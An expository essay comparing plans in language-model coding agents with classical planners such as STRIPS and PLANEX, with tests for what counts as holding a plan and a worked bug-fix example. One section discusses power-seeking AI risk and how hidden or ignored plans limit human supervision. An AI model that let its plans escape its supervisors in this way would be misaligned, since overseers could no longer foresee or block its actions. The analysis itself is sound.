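# Explicit plans in language-model agents compared with classical AI planners

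## Planners, agents and a task for both

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with working out a course of action before carrying it out. Its central tool is the classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a stated starting situation to a stated goal, using explicit descriptions of what each action requires and what it changes. A language-model agent consists of a language model, like the ones behind chatbots, and a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the commands in its output and feeds back the results. Many of these agents also produce plans, in the form of numbered steps, to-do lists, progress notes or trees of alternatives. The two fields build their plans very differently, and it is not obvious that the two kinds of plan do the same job.

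Classical AI planning grew out of robotics. From 1966 to 1972, a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera that moved among boxes in a set of connected rooms. *Shakey the Robot* (1984), edited by Nilsson, reprints the group's technical reports. A program named STRIPS put together sequences of the robot's built-in actions, and another, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried them out. Language-model agents came half a century later. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) places them third, after symbolic agents that run on hand-written rules and agents that learn by trial and error. Most current designs derive from ReAct, a 2022 method in which the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. In May 2024, *SWE-agent*, by Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, presented an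 agent that could move around a software project, edit its files and run its tests. It solved 12.5% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and requests from the code-hosting site GitHub, which was the best result at the time.

### States, actions and search

Suppose a woman wants to post a letter. She is at home with the letter and some money, and the letter has no stamp on it. Planning researchers call a collection of facts like this a *state*. An *action* turns one state into another, and only some actions are possible in any given state. She can buy a stamp only if she is in the shop with money, and afterwards she has a stamp and less money. The *goal* is a condition that a state may or may not meet. Here, the letter must be in the postbox with a stamp on it, but the woman can be anywhere. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, that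 ends in a state meeting the goal. In this case, she could walk to the shop, buy a stamp, stick it on the letter, walk to the postbox and drop the letter in.

*Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) gives the same definition in symbols. Here $s_0$ is the initial state, $A(s)$ is the set of actions possible in state $s$, $f(a,s)$ is the state that results from doing $a$ in $s$, and $S_G$ is the set of states that meet the goal. A plan is then a sequence $a_1,\dots,a_m$ in which every $a_i$ belongs to $A(s_{i-1})$, every $s_i$ equals $f(a_i,s_{i-1})$, and the last state $s_m$ lies in $S_G$. This definition lets a program check a proposed plan step by step. If somebody crosses out "buy a stamp", the check fails at the step where the woman sticks a stamp on, because that action is impossible in the state she has reached.

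Finding a plan is harder than checking one. A planner can start at $s_0$, apply each possible action, and repeat this from each resulting state until it reaches a goal state. But the number of possible states grows quickly. Ten true-or-false facts allow 1,024 combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion. Most classical planners, including Fast Forward and Fast Downward, therefore use *heuristic search*: they estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the promising ones first. The planner searches through descriptions of states, and the woman does not leave the house until the search is over.

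Classical planning also makes the strong assumptions that the starting state is fully known, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that nothing changes the world except the actions in the plan. A plan to buy something from a shop can therefore be a correct answer to the problem as stated and still fail because the shop has closed early.

### A language model in a loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are short pieces such as words or parts of words. The model then generates new tokens one at a time, each based on all the tokens before it. The *context window* is the maximum combined number of input and output tokens in one call to the model.

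Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns such a model into something that acts. The program around the model builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, details about the computer it is running on, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format to do something specific, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the program runs it, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

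This surrounding program is the *scaffold*, which many engineers call a "harness". In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven such programs. They treat the two words as near-synonyms, but keep "harness" for the finished product where they need a distinction. One program in their study, mini-SWE-agent, needs only about 100 lines of code for a loop, a prompt template, a single tool and a couple of limits, while the largest commercial ones run to a million lines. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use a plain loop of thought, action and observation as their main control structure. Others add fixed stages or a search through alternative attempts.

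Codex sends the conversation so far with every request, because the server keeps no record of it between requests. A list of steps that the model wrote twenty calls ago can affect the next action only if it is still in the prompt or in a file that can be read back into it. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one user request, and when the conversation approaches the length limit, the scaffold compacts it. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block that the user cannot read. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a summary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A plan written at the start could be lost in the same way.

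Codex has one component with "plan" in its name, a tool called `update_plan`. The scaffold offers it to the model alongside tools for running commands and searching the web. The model can choose whether to call it, and each call takes a plan and, optionally, an explanation.

### A bug, a patch and a late edit

Software repair suits a comparison of planners and agents because it has a conventional order of work. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) describe the order that several scaffolds include in their standing instructions: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. They call such a plan "advisory", meaning that it appears in the prompt but nothing forces the agent to follow it.

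In this invented example, an online shop has a bug that stops the discount code from working when a customer buys a single item. An agent receives the bug report and has to submit a fix. It searches the project and finds the file that calculates prices. It writes a test in which one item costing £20, with a 10% discount, should come to £18. The program returns £20, which reproduces the bug. The agent edits the pricing file and runs the test again, and the program returns £18. The agent now only has to submit the fix, but before it does, one of the shop's programmers, who is working on something else, changes how the same file rounds prices.

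The programmer's edit may be harmless, or it may have broken the repair. The test passed before the edit and nobody has run it since, so it makes sense to run it again before submitting. What would each kind of system have to store in order to notice the edit? Noticing here requires only that the edit cause the system to do something other than submit.

In a system built around a classical planner, the stored state could record that the current version of the pricing file has passed its test. The description of submitting would list that fact as a requirement, and the description of editing would say that any edit cancels it. Some part of the system would also have to check the file before each step and update the state. After an edit, a routine check would then find that submitting is no longer possible but running the test is. A planner alone outputs its five steps and stops, without checking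 the file again. In *Shakey* (2017), by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, Peter Hart, one of the robot's builders, writes of a "chasm" between a planner that only has to print its plan and one whose robot has to carry the plan out in a world where things go wrong. The system also depends on the person who writes the action descriptions. If that person forgets to write that edits cancel test results, the system will submit the untested file because the plan is formally correct under those descriptions.

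The SRI group staged a similar interruption. In an experiment that Nilsson reprints, and that the group later carried out and filmed, Shakey had to push a box against a door in a room two doorways away. While the robot was on its way, the experimenters put another box in front of the second doorway. A vision program found the box, worked out its size and position, named it BOX3 and recorded in the robot's model of the world that the door was blocked. The robot could not continue its current movement with the door blocked, so control returned to PLANEX, which found that the same general plan would also work by way of a different room. The recovery relied on two things that people had written down beforehand. First, the stated requirements for passing through a door included that it be unblocked, so a program could check that requirement against the updated model. Second, the designers had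 marked the contents of this room as unknown, which is why the robot stopped to take a picture. They had listed the contents of every other room as known, and the programs ran on the assumption that no new objects would appear there.

The language-model agent stores its record of events mostly as text. Its prompt contains the bug report, the record of its own edit and a line reporting that the test passed. After the programmer's change that line is still there, and nothing in the prompt shows that the file has changed unless the scaffold adds it. Anthropic says that Claude Code adds a note to the conversation when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk. Given such a note, a capable model may well run the test again. This has one advantage over the planner, because nobody has to write down in advance that edits cancel test results. A model trained on a great deal of programming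 can make that connection itself. But the connection is not stored anywhere in the scaffold, so a person reading the agent's files beforehand could not tell whether the model would make it.

A scaffold could also enforce the connection, for example by saving a digital fingerprint of the pricing file with the test result and blocking submission whenever the file doesn't match it. This takes a few lines of ordinary code and no planner, and it works whatever the model writes, but it covers only the one dependency that a programmer thought of. A to-do list with a tick next to "validate" would be weaker than either arrangement, because the tick records that the step took place but not which version of the file was tested.

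### Where is the plan?

In a classical planner, the plan is most naturally the sequence that the search returns, although Shakey's recovery used much more than a sequence. In a language-model agent, the plan might be the workflow in its standing instructions, the list it passes to a tool such as `update_plan`, the sentence of reasoning before a command, or a file of notes. There may also be no plan outside the neural network. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, look for plans in a model's weights and activations, which is a separate inquiry from looking for them in text, files and program data that people can open and edit.

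*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that the newest models can compete with the best classical planners on newly created planning problems. But a system can solve such problems very well without keeping a plan that anyone could locate, read or change.

The usual descriptions of agents do not help much here. Surveys sort them by capabilities such as "planning" and "reflection", and Rombaut objects that an agent running an elaborate tree search over possible patches and one that simply retries until the tests pass both come out as planning agents. The formal model of Arunkumar and colleagues is more precise and just as generous. At each step $t$ the language model produces a "thought or plan" $Z_t$, and the action $A_t$ is then drawn from a probability distribution that depends on it and on the agent's memory $M_t$:

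$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters. $Z_t$ may be a structured plan with several levels or a simple chain of reasoning, so any agent that writes a sentence before it acts has a plan by definition. The formula also assumes that the action depends on what the model wrote. That dependence is worth checking for the agent in the pricing file, which has "validate, then submit" in its prompt and an outdated test result.

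## What it takes for a system to hold a plan

A *represented plan* is an identifiable structure in a system that stands for future actions and helps to produce them. This definition is deliberately narrow, because there is little point in asking whether an agent has a plan if every sentence that precedes an action counts as one. A list of errands is a represented plan if the person running the errands follows it, but even a sensible list doesn't count if it stays in a drawer and plays no part in what the person does.

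Brian Cantwell Smith's 1982 MIT dissertation is a well-known source in AI for the idea of looking for structures that both mean something and affect behaviour. Its "knowledge representation hypothesis", reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (2004), is that any intelligent process in a machine will contain ingredients that outside observers naturally read as a statement of what the process knows. Whether or not anyone reads them that way, those ingredients also "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour. "Formal" means that the machinery responds to the shape of the structures and not to their meaning. A University at Buffalo commentary on the passage remarks that structures with a causal role must really be there, and that this is only a hypothesis. An engineer can apply the hypothesis to one machine without accepting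 it for all intelligence, by looking for the structures and testing whether they affect what the machine does.

### Seven tests

The following seven tests come from several sources, and no single author lists them all. Two are based on Smith's hypothesis and two others on the classical definition of a plan. Much of the rest draws on *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), which sketches a design for an agent with limited time to think.

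*Separability* means that somebody can locate the plan, read it and edit it apart from the rest of the system. A shopping list meets this test, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program does not. An observer says the program thinks it should get its queen out early, but the program contains no such rule that someone could delete. Locating the structure is Smith's requirement, and editing is a practical addition. Readability comes in degrees. *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) tied explicitness to the amount of computation a user needs to extract the information. For example, the numeral 5 gives a number directly, but "the fifth root of 3125" has to be worked out. Reading a sentence also takes effort, so too strict a limit would rule out nearly every English sentence and be a poor standard for plans in words. The encrypted block that Codex keeps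 when it shortens a long conversation fails any standard of readability, at least for the user, who can find it but cannot read it.

A *testable goal* is one that something in the system can check. The idea comes from classical planning, where a state either belongs to the set of goal states or does not. "One £20 item costs £18 after the discount" is testable because running a test shows whether it is true, whereas "Make the checkout better" is not testable until somebody says what would count as better.

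The third test is whether the system holds an *action model*, meaning a representation of what each step requires and what it will change. Bratman and colleagues give their agent a library of beliefs about which actions achieve which effects under which conditions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) similarly describes planning as using a model of how actions cause outcomes to select actions whose outcomes rate highly. A stored entry for "submit the patch" passes if it lists a passed test as a requirement. The note "shop, stamp, postbox" fails because it does not mention that stamps cost money. The woman knows that, and a language model probably knows the equivalent facts about software, but knowledge in a model's weights does not count because the test concerns structures that people can open and inspect.

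If the woman also wants milk, a numbered list might put the stamp second and the milk third, but it wouldn't show that she can still post the letter if the shop has run out of milk. The list gives an order but lacks a *dependency structure*, a record of which steps rely on the results of others. A builder's schedule has this structure if it makes painting depend on dry plaster but allows the doors to be delivered at any time. Bratman and colleagues come close to this idea when they describe plans as ends with subplans filled in underneath. But Horton and Hirst (1993), in *Knowledge About Planning*, noted that little had been said about exactly what decomposition, the relation between a plan and its parts, means. The stricter requirement that a plan link each result to the steps that use it comes from classical planning.

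*Comparison of alternatives* requires the system to have chosen its plan from several candidates by comparing their predicted outcomes. The agent in Bratman and colleagues' paper has decided to read a certain book today. One component proposes going to the library or to the bookshop, a filter removes any option that conflicts with her existing plans, and another component weighs the remaining options. Her choice of the library meets the requirement. Bratman and colleagues argue that an agent must both find options and weigh them, whereas AI researchers had automated only the search for means and decision theorists had weighed only options that somebody had already supplied. The usual four-step repair workflow does not meet the requirement when the scaffold's developers have written it into the standing instructions, because the agent did not choose it, even though it may be an excellent order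 of work. An agent that writes five plans and takes the last one without comparing them also fails.

*Governing action* is the test on which most of the argument about language-model agents turns. What the system does must depend on the plan, so that a different plan would produce different actions. Let $p$ and $q$ be two plans that call for different actions, and let $x$ be everything else about the situation. At a minimum, some action $a$ must satisfy

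$$\Pr(a \mid x, p) \neq \Pr(a \mid x, q).$$

A language model passes this test too easily, because almost any change to the prompt, even replacing the plan with a poem, shifts the output a little. The test must therefore also require that the actions $p$ calls for be more likely under $p$ than under $q$. A player piano passes, since punching a different hole in the roll makes it play a different note. An itinerary typed up after the trip fails, because changing it can't affect what the traveler did.

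The requirement combines Smith's causal role with what Bratman and colleagues call commitment. In their example, an agent who has planned to attend a meeting stops weighing whether to go, works out how to get there and ignores options that would make her miss it. Horton and Hirst report that Martha Pollack, one of those colleagues, later argued that a plan is a set of mental attitudes towards a structured object. On that view, one person can treat a sequence of steps as only a recipe while another firmly intends to carry it out.

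*Monitoring and revision* means comparing expected results with observed ones and repairing the plan when they differ. Shakey meets this requirement when it recovers from the blocked doorway. A sprinkler on a timer does not, because it waters the lawn even in the rain. Bratman and colleagues want plans to be fairly stable, because an agent who reconsiders after every surprise saves no deliberation by planning, but they recognize that an agent who never reconsiders will miss changes that matter. They therefore give their agent an override mechanism that reopens a settled plan under certain conditions. They leave the question of how the agent would monitor its plans for later work.

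### Four awkward cases

The table applies the tests to a thermostat, a lookup table that lists the best action for every possible situation, a recipe that nobody reads, and a satellite-navigation device that the driver ignores.

| Test | Thermostat | Lookup table | Unread recipe | Ignored route-finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testable goal | Yes | No | No | Yes |
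| Action model | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Dependency structure | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Comparison of alternatives | No | No | No | Yes |
| Governing action | No | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring and revision | No | No | No | Yes |

A thermostat has only a target temperature and a way of checking it. It compares the room's temperature with the target, but not with any prediction of what the heating would do, so if the boiler breaks, it will signal for heat all night. Carlsmith also excludes thermostats, along with forest fires and balls rolling down hills, because none of them does anything close enough to planning with a model of the world.

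The lookup table is harder to rule out as a system that holds a plan. It copes with every interruption because each new situation has its own row, and editing a row changes what the system does. Its rows stand for actions the system would take, so it only just meets the bare definition of a represented plan. But no row records what its action is for or what should come next. If anyone did any planning, it was the person who compiled the table. AI researchers once debated such systems. Marcel Schoppers had proposed "universal plans", and Matthew Ginsberg objected that their size grows exponentially, as Chapman recounts in a reply in *AI Magazine*. A complete table covering thirty true-or-false facts would need just over a billion rows, one for each possible state. A real system that behaved like a perfect table in a complicated world would have to use a more compact internal method, and its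 behaviour alone would not show what that method was.

A recipe in a cookbook starts to guide action only when someone follows it, though its text stays the same. Bratman and colleagues make the same distinction between "plans-as-recipes", which an agent merely knows about, and plans that she has adopted.

The route-finder passes six of the seven tests, and it recalculates whenever the driver takes a different turning, but the driver still decides where the car goes. The number of tests passed therefore shouldn't settle whether a system holds a plan. The verdict also depends on what counts as the system. The route governs the device's own actions, because it determines which instructions the device announces, but it doesn't govern the actions of the larger system that includes the car and driver. The same difficulty arises with a language-model agent when one part of the scaffold keeps a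 plan but the model chooses commands without using it.

### Holding a plan, looking planned, planning well

People who say that an agent "plans" may mean that it holds a plan, that its behaviour looks planned, or that its plans are good. A route-finder with last year's map can hold a detailed plan that fails because it crosses a closed bridge. The lookup table's behaviour looks planned, although the table holds no plan. And a language model can print a correct solution to a planning problem, as the newest ones do in the experiments of Corrêa and colleagues, without any part of the system then acting on it.

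Showing that a plan is good and showing that a system holds it take different evidence. Anyone can check whether a plan is good by running through its steps against a correct description of the actions, without knowing where the plan came from. Finding out whether a system holds the plan requires opening the system up and changing things, because behaviour alone cannot settle the question. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, describes the same problem in deciding whether a device that behaves exactly like an intelligent actor is intelligent. Someone may answer that the process inside has to be the same as well. But if the only criterion for the same process is the same inputs and outputs, this requirement adds nothing to the behavioural test, and if there is some other criterion, no behavioural test can apply it.

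Carlsmith deliberately defines planning by behaviour. In his definition, a system engages in "agentic planning" if it uses a model of the world to form plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. The system can use any algorithm or form of representation, as long as what it does is close enough to planning in this sense to justify the same predictions. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, qualifies. He leaves open whether AlphaStar qualifies, although it carries out complex strategies in the video game StarCraft over long stretches of play. His definition excludes systems that only generate plans. A language model does not become an agentic planner by completing the sentence "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan", because it has not written the plan to promote any objective of its own.

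### Plans as resources for improvising

In the 1980s several researchers argued that this way of thinking overstates the role of plans. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, contrast two views. On the "plan-as-program" view, a clever planner writes out the steps and a stupid executive carries them out mechanically, returning control to the planner when it gets stuck. On the "plan-as-communication" view, which they prefer, a plan is more like directions from a friend. The person using it decides what to do at each moment, taking the plan into account along with other things.

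Agre and Chapman make four objections to treating plans as programs. The first three are that constructing such plans is computationally intractable, that the world changes in ways no planner foresaw, and that an unintelligent system that executes the plan needs far more detail than anyone could supply. The fourth, which they emphasize most, is that a plan's wording doesn't determine which objects it refers to. An instruction to put block A on block B assumes that the robot can tell which block is A, but outside the laboratory, blocks, suitcases and parked cars don't carry labels.

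Their own program, Pengi, plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. In one position, no cube is in line with the bee. A planner would produce four steps: go to the left of a certain cube, kick it so that it stops against another cube, go round to the top of it, and kick it at the bee. Pengi may well do the same four things without making a plan. It makes the last kick because a cube beside the penguin is now in line with a bee, whereas a planner's executive would make that kick because it had reached step four.

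They also describe an experiment in which Agre wrote one sentence of directions from his flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. Three people who did not know the area followed it without difficulty. The directions did not mention a fence that the walkers had to go around, and they named a street that had no sign near the junction. The walkers worked out both problems when they got there.

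Suchman, an anthropologist working at Xerox, reached a similar position by studying people trying to use a photocopier. In her preface she borrows a comparison between two navigators. The European charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and responds to the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to the island at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman holds that all action is fundamentally like the Truk navigator's, however much planning comes first. She compares a plan to a map, which is useful only because the traveller can also look at the ground. In the second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, published some twenty years later, she still maintained that prescriptions for action presuppose activity they cannot fully specify.

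These objections most weaken the tests for an action model and a dependency structure. Agre's directions contained very little of either and worked well, so a plan for a competent reader can do without them. The objections also somewhat weaken the requirement that the goal be testable, because Suchman observes that people often recognise what they wanted only after they have come across it. The monitoring test also looks too narrow. Agre and Chapman compare replanning after a breakdown to waiting for the car to hit something before changing direction. They add that an opportunity can be as good a reason to change course as a failure. For example, someone on the way to the kitchen for a pen should stop if there is one on the desk outside.

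A plan governs action, in the sense tested here, if a different plan would have led to different actions. This can be true even if, as both works argue, plans do not determine what people do. Had Agre written "right out the door", his three walkers would presumably have set off the other way, at least until they noticed that something was wrong. The directions therefore pass the test, even though nobody executed them like a program.

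Even the critics Agre and Chapman write that many activities require plans, and Agre says elsewhere that people regularly make and use them. Chapman was blunter in *AI Magazine*, where he called plans neither necessary nor necessarily useful in activity. *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) defends symbolic AI against the strong thesis that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday life. Part of the criticism does not apply to Bratman and colleagues, who also regard detailed plans for the distant future as mostly useless. Their agent commits herself to buying a book while leaving open how she will pay for it. Pengi fails nearly all of the tests, which is the right result for a program whose builders say that it neither makes nor uses plans.

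The part of the objection that still holds is a distinction between two ways a plan can govern action. Program code reads an *enforced plan* to decide which step runs next, much as on the plan-as-program view. An *advisory plan*, like the workflow in a coding agent's prompt, works as communication. Agre and Chapman guessed that if their video game got harder, Pengi might need a plan in natural language "or something very much like it", which would not have to be exhaustive because its user would not be stupid. The plans that language models now write for themselves fit this description fairly well.

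Researchers who measure whether agents follow their plans can mistake a necessary detour for a failure to follow the plan. Agre and Chapman recorded pairs of people playing arcade games together. When one player called "Turn left!", the other sometimes turned right first to kill a monster that would otherwise have shot her in the back, and both players considered the instruction carried out. A researcher who compared her moves with the instruction one by one would have scored her as disobedient.

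### Why a risk analysis might use both kinds of test

Carlsmith's report is about the possibility that advanced AI systems will seek power over people because power is useful for almost any objective. A behavioural standard makes sense for that argument, because a definition that required plans to be kept in a file would exclude systems that plan entirely inside their weights, which could be just as dangerous.

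Behavioural tests are limited to the situations somebody thought to try. A planner and an incomplete lookup table could act identically in a thousand trials. In a situation outside those trials, the table may have no entry, while the planner can combine familiar actions in an order nobody has seen before. An analyst who knew how each system worked would therefore expect them to behave very differently in new situations.

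Architecture also determines where people can step in. If code enforces a plan, a supervisor can read the next step before it runs and block it. If the plan is advisory, how well a supervisor can use it to predict the next step depends on how closely the model follows it. A plan that the model ignores is worse for the supervisor than no plan, because the supervisor may rely on it.

The planning doesn't have to happen in a single component, either. *Decomposing Agency* argues that the features of an agent can sit in separate components joined by scaffolding, and that a system could supply useful plans for a user's goals without having goals of its own in any meaningful sense. Carlsmith likewise allows that an agentic planner may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans in this way. Someone who tested only the language model might conclude that it is harmless because it only writes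 plans, and overlook the few lines of code that carry them out.

However, the architectural tests cannot rule out planning. An agent with no plan in its prompt or files would fail all seven and might still be planning several steps ahead in its weights. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that it will be easy to tell whether a system is engaging in agentic planning.

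## How symbolic planners represent goals, actions and plans

People write down everything a classical planner works with: the starting state, the goal, and an operator for each action it may choose. This makes the seven tests easier to apply to a planner than to a language model. Most planners still describe actions in much the same way as STRIPS, the program that planned for the robot Shakey.

### Operators

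A STRIPS operator has three parts. The *precondition* states what must be true before the action can happen, the *delete list* names the facts that stop being true, and the *add list* names the facts that become true. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give the example of GOTHRU, which stands for the robot going through door $d$ from room $r_1$ into room $r_2$:

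- Precondition: the robot is in $r_1$, and $d$ connects $r_1$ with $r_2$.
- Delete list: any statement about which room the robot is in.
- Add list: the robot is in $r_2$.

To apply an operator, the planner takes its description of the state, removes the facts on the delete list and then puts in the facts on the add list. With $f(a,s)$ again standing for the state that results from doing action $a$ in state $s$,

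$$f(a,s) = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a),$$

and $a$ is possible in $s$ only if its precondition is true there.

Suppose the robot is in room R1 and door D1 connects R1 with R2. Applying the operator GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) replaces "the robot is in R1" with "the robot is in R2" in the planner's description, but does not move the robot. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) distinguish an operator from its routine, the program that moves the robot.

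Neither of GOTHRU's lists mentions the boxes, so STRIPS assumes that they stay where they were. An earlier system by Green described actions purely in logic and needed extra rules for whatever an action leaves alone, such as a rule that objects do not move when the robot does. After every imagined step, the system might have to prove again that a certain box was still in its place. To avoid this, Nilsson and Fikes decided to name only what changes and let everything else carry over. Planning researchers sometimes call this the STRIPS assumption (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990, *AI Planning*). It keeps operators short, but if someone forgets to put a fact on a delete list, STRIPS treats the action as preserving that fact.

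### The planner's loop

STRIPS works mostly backwards from the goal. Fikes and colleagues break its inner loop down into four steps:

1. Take a goal and try to prove it from the current state description. If the proof succeeds, go to step 4.
2. Otherwise, choose an operator whose add list would allow the proof to continue.
3. Make that operator's precondition the new goal and return to step 1.
4. If the goal just proved is the original one, stop. Otherwise, apply the operator whose precondition it was, and return to step 1 with the new state description.

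In their example, the robot is in R1, a box is in R2 next door, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS cannot prove the goal from the starting state. The operator PUSHTHRU, which pushes an object through a door, would put the box in R1, but it requires the robot to be in the same room as the box. That requirement becomes the new goal. GOTHRU would achieve it, and GOTHRU's precondition is already true. STRIPS therefore applies GOTHRU to its description, finds that the precondition of PUSHTHRU now holds, applies PUSHTHRU and proves the original goal. Several operators often look useful at step 2, so the program searches a tree of possibilities rather than following a single path from the goal back to the start.

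### The bug fix as a planning problem

The same form can describe the online shop's broken discount code. At the start, somebody has reported the bug and the project is open, meaning it accepts changes. The goal is "fix submitted".

| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate | bug reported | | file located |
| Reproduce | file located | | test written |
| Patch | file located, test written | tests pass | patch in place |
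| Validate | test written, patch in place | | tests pass |
| Submit | project open, patch in place, tests pass | | fix submitted |
| Ask to reopen | | | project open |

The important entry is "tests pass", which Validate adds, Submit requires and Patch deletes. Patch is the only action in this small model that edits the file. Any other editing action would also need to delete "tests pass".

Given these operators, the planner starts from "fix submitted" and finds that only Submit adds it. Submit needs a passing test, which leads to Validate, and Validate needs a patch, which leads to Patch. Patch leads to Reproduce and Locate, and Locate's precondition is true at the start. The planner never considers Ask to reopen because the project is already open.

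Planners today usually read operators in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a shared format that allows different planners to work on the same problem file. Patch might look like this in PDDL:

```
(:action patch
  :parameters (?f)
  :precondition (and (located ?f) (test-written ?f))
  :effect (and (patched ?f) (not (tests-pass ?f))))
```

The question mark makes `?f` a variable, so one description covers every file in the project. Additions and deletions go in one list of effects, where "not" marks a deletion.

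### Storing the reasons for each step

The planner returns the plan Locate, Reproduce, Patch, Validate, Submit. During the search, it determined that Validate was needed because Submit requires a passing test, but the returned plan does not include that reason. Someone who saw only the five names could not tell whether Validate was necessary.

Such bare lists are normal. Fikes and colleagues describe the final output of STRIPS as a list of operators with their parameters filled in. Half a century later, *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) still defines a plan as a sequence of operators. Anyone who has the operators can work out the reasons for each step again, but the plan includes those reasons only if someone chooses to store them.

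The SRI group did store them, because PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey's actions, needed them. According to *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971), PLANEX received the list of actions, the facts each action adds, and the facts STRIPS had used to prove each precondition and the goal. It could then work out whether the plan had produced the expected results so far, which part still had to run, and whether that part could run in the current state of the world.

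By 1972 the group was keeping all of this in a *triangle table*. Each row is a step that needs certain facts, and the last row is the goal. Each column is a source of facts, either the initial state or an earlier step. This is the table for the bug fix:

| Needed by | Initial state | Locate | Reproduce | Patch | Validate | Submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Locate | bug reported | | | | | |
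| 2. Reproduce | | file located | | | | |
| 3. Patch | | file located | test written | | | |
| 4. Validate | | | test written | patch in place | | |
| 5. Submit | project open | | | patch in place | tests pass | |
| 6. Goal | | | | | | fix submitted |

The upper right of the table is empty because no step can rely on a later one, and the resulting triangular shape gives the table its name. The SRI group also listed facts that no later step used, and marked the ones that were used with an asterisk. This table includes only the facts that later steps use.

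For any step, the table shows what must be true for the rest of the plan to work from that point. Fikes and colleagues call this set of facts a *kernel*. Kernel 4, for example, consists of everything in rows 4 to 6 that comes from the initial state or from steps 1 to 3. Kernels can also be computed backwards. The last kernel is the goal, and each earlier one contains what its own step $a_i$ needs, plus whatever the next kernel contains that $a_i$ does not supply:

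$$K_i = \mathrm{Pre}(a_i) \cup (K_{i+1} \setminus \mathrm{Add}(a_i)).$$

For the bug fix, this gives six kernels:

| Kernel | Facts that must be true | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | fix submitted | Stop |
| 5 | project open, patch in place, tests pass | Submit |
| 4 | project open, test written, patch in place | Validate |
| 3 | project open, file located, test written | Patch |
| 2 | project open, file located | Reproduce |
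| 1 | project open, bug reported | Locate |

"File located" last appears in kernel 3. It stays true afterwards, but no step from Validate onwards uses it. "Project open" appears in five kernels, although only Submit needs it, because no step in the plan would make it true again if it became false.

### Running the plan

Before every action, PLANEX tests the kernels from last to first. If the last one is true, the task is finished. Otherwise, PLANEX runs the step for the highest-numbered true kernel and tests again. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

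Suppose Validate has just run and the test has passed. Kernel 5 is true, so the next step would be Submit. Then the other programmer edits the pricing file. A checking routine compares the file with the version that passed and, because they differ, removes "tests pass" from the stored state. PLANEX checks kernel 6, which is false because nobody has submitted anything, and then kernel 5, which has just become false. Kernel 4 is true because the test still exists and the patch is still in the file, so PLANEX runs Validate again. If the test passes again, kernel 5 becomes true and PLANEX submits the fix.

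PLANEX has no special rule for late edits, and would do the same if "tests pass" had become false for any other reason. But it reads only the stored state, not the file, so it depends entirely on the checking routine to keep that state accurate.

The same procedure skips steps whose effects already hold. While looking for the pricing file, the agent might find a failing test that someone has already written for this bug. Once the stored state includes "test written", kernel 3 is true and PLANEX goes straight from Locate to Patch. If a colleague submits a fix in the meantime, kernel 6 becomes true and PLANEX stops. Fikes and colleagues noticed that this also corrects some of the planner's mistakes. STRIPS occasionally produced a plan in which one step exactly undid the step before it, and PLANEX would skip both because the later kernel was already true.

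Replanning is needed when rerunning or skipping steps is not enough. If the release manager closes the project to changes just before Submit, kernels 1 to 5 all become false. PLANEX then gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal. One step, Ask to reopen, makes kernel 5 true again, and the original plan then continues with Submit. Fikes expected that, after many interruptions, the robot would need only one or two such steps to return to its plan. Testing the kernels took a lot of computing time because each test called a theorem prover, so PLANEX avoided testing the same entry twice; in this example, finding "project open" false once rules out all five kernels.

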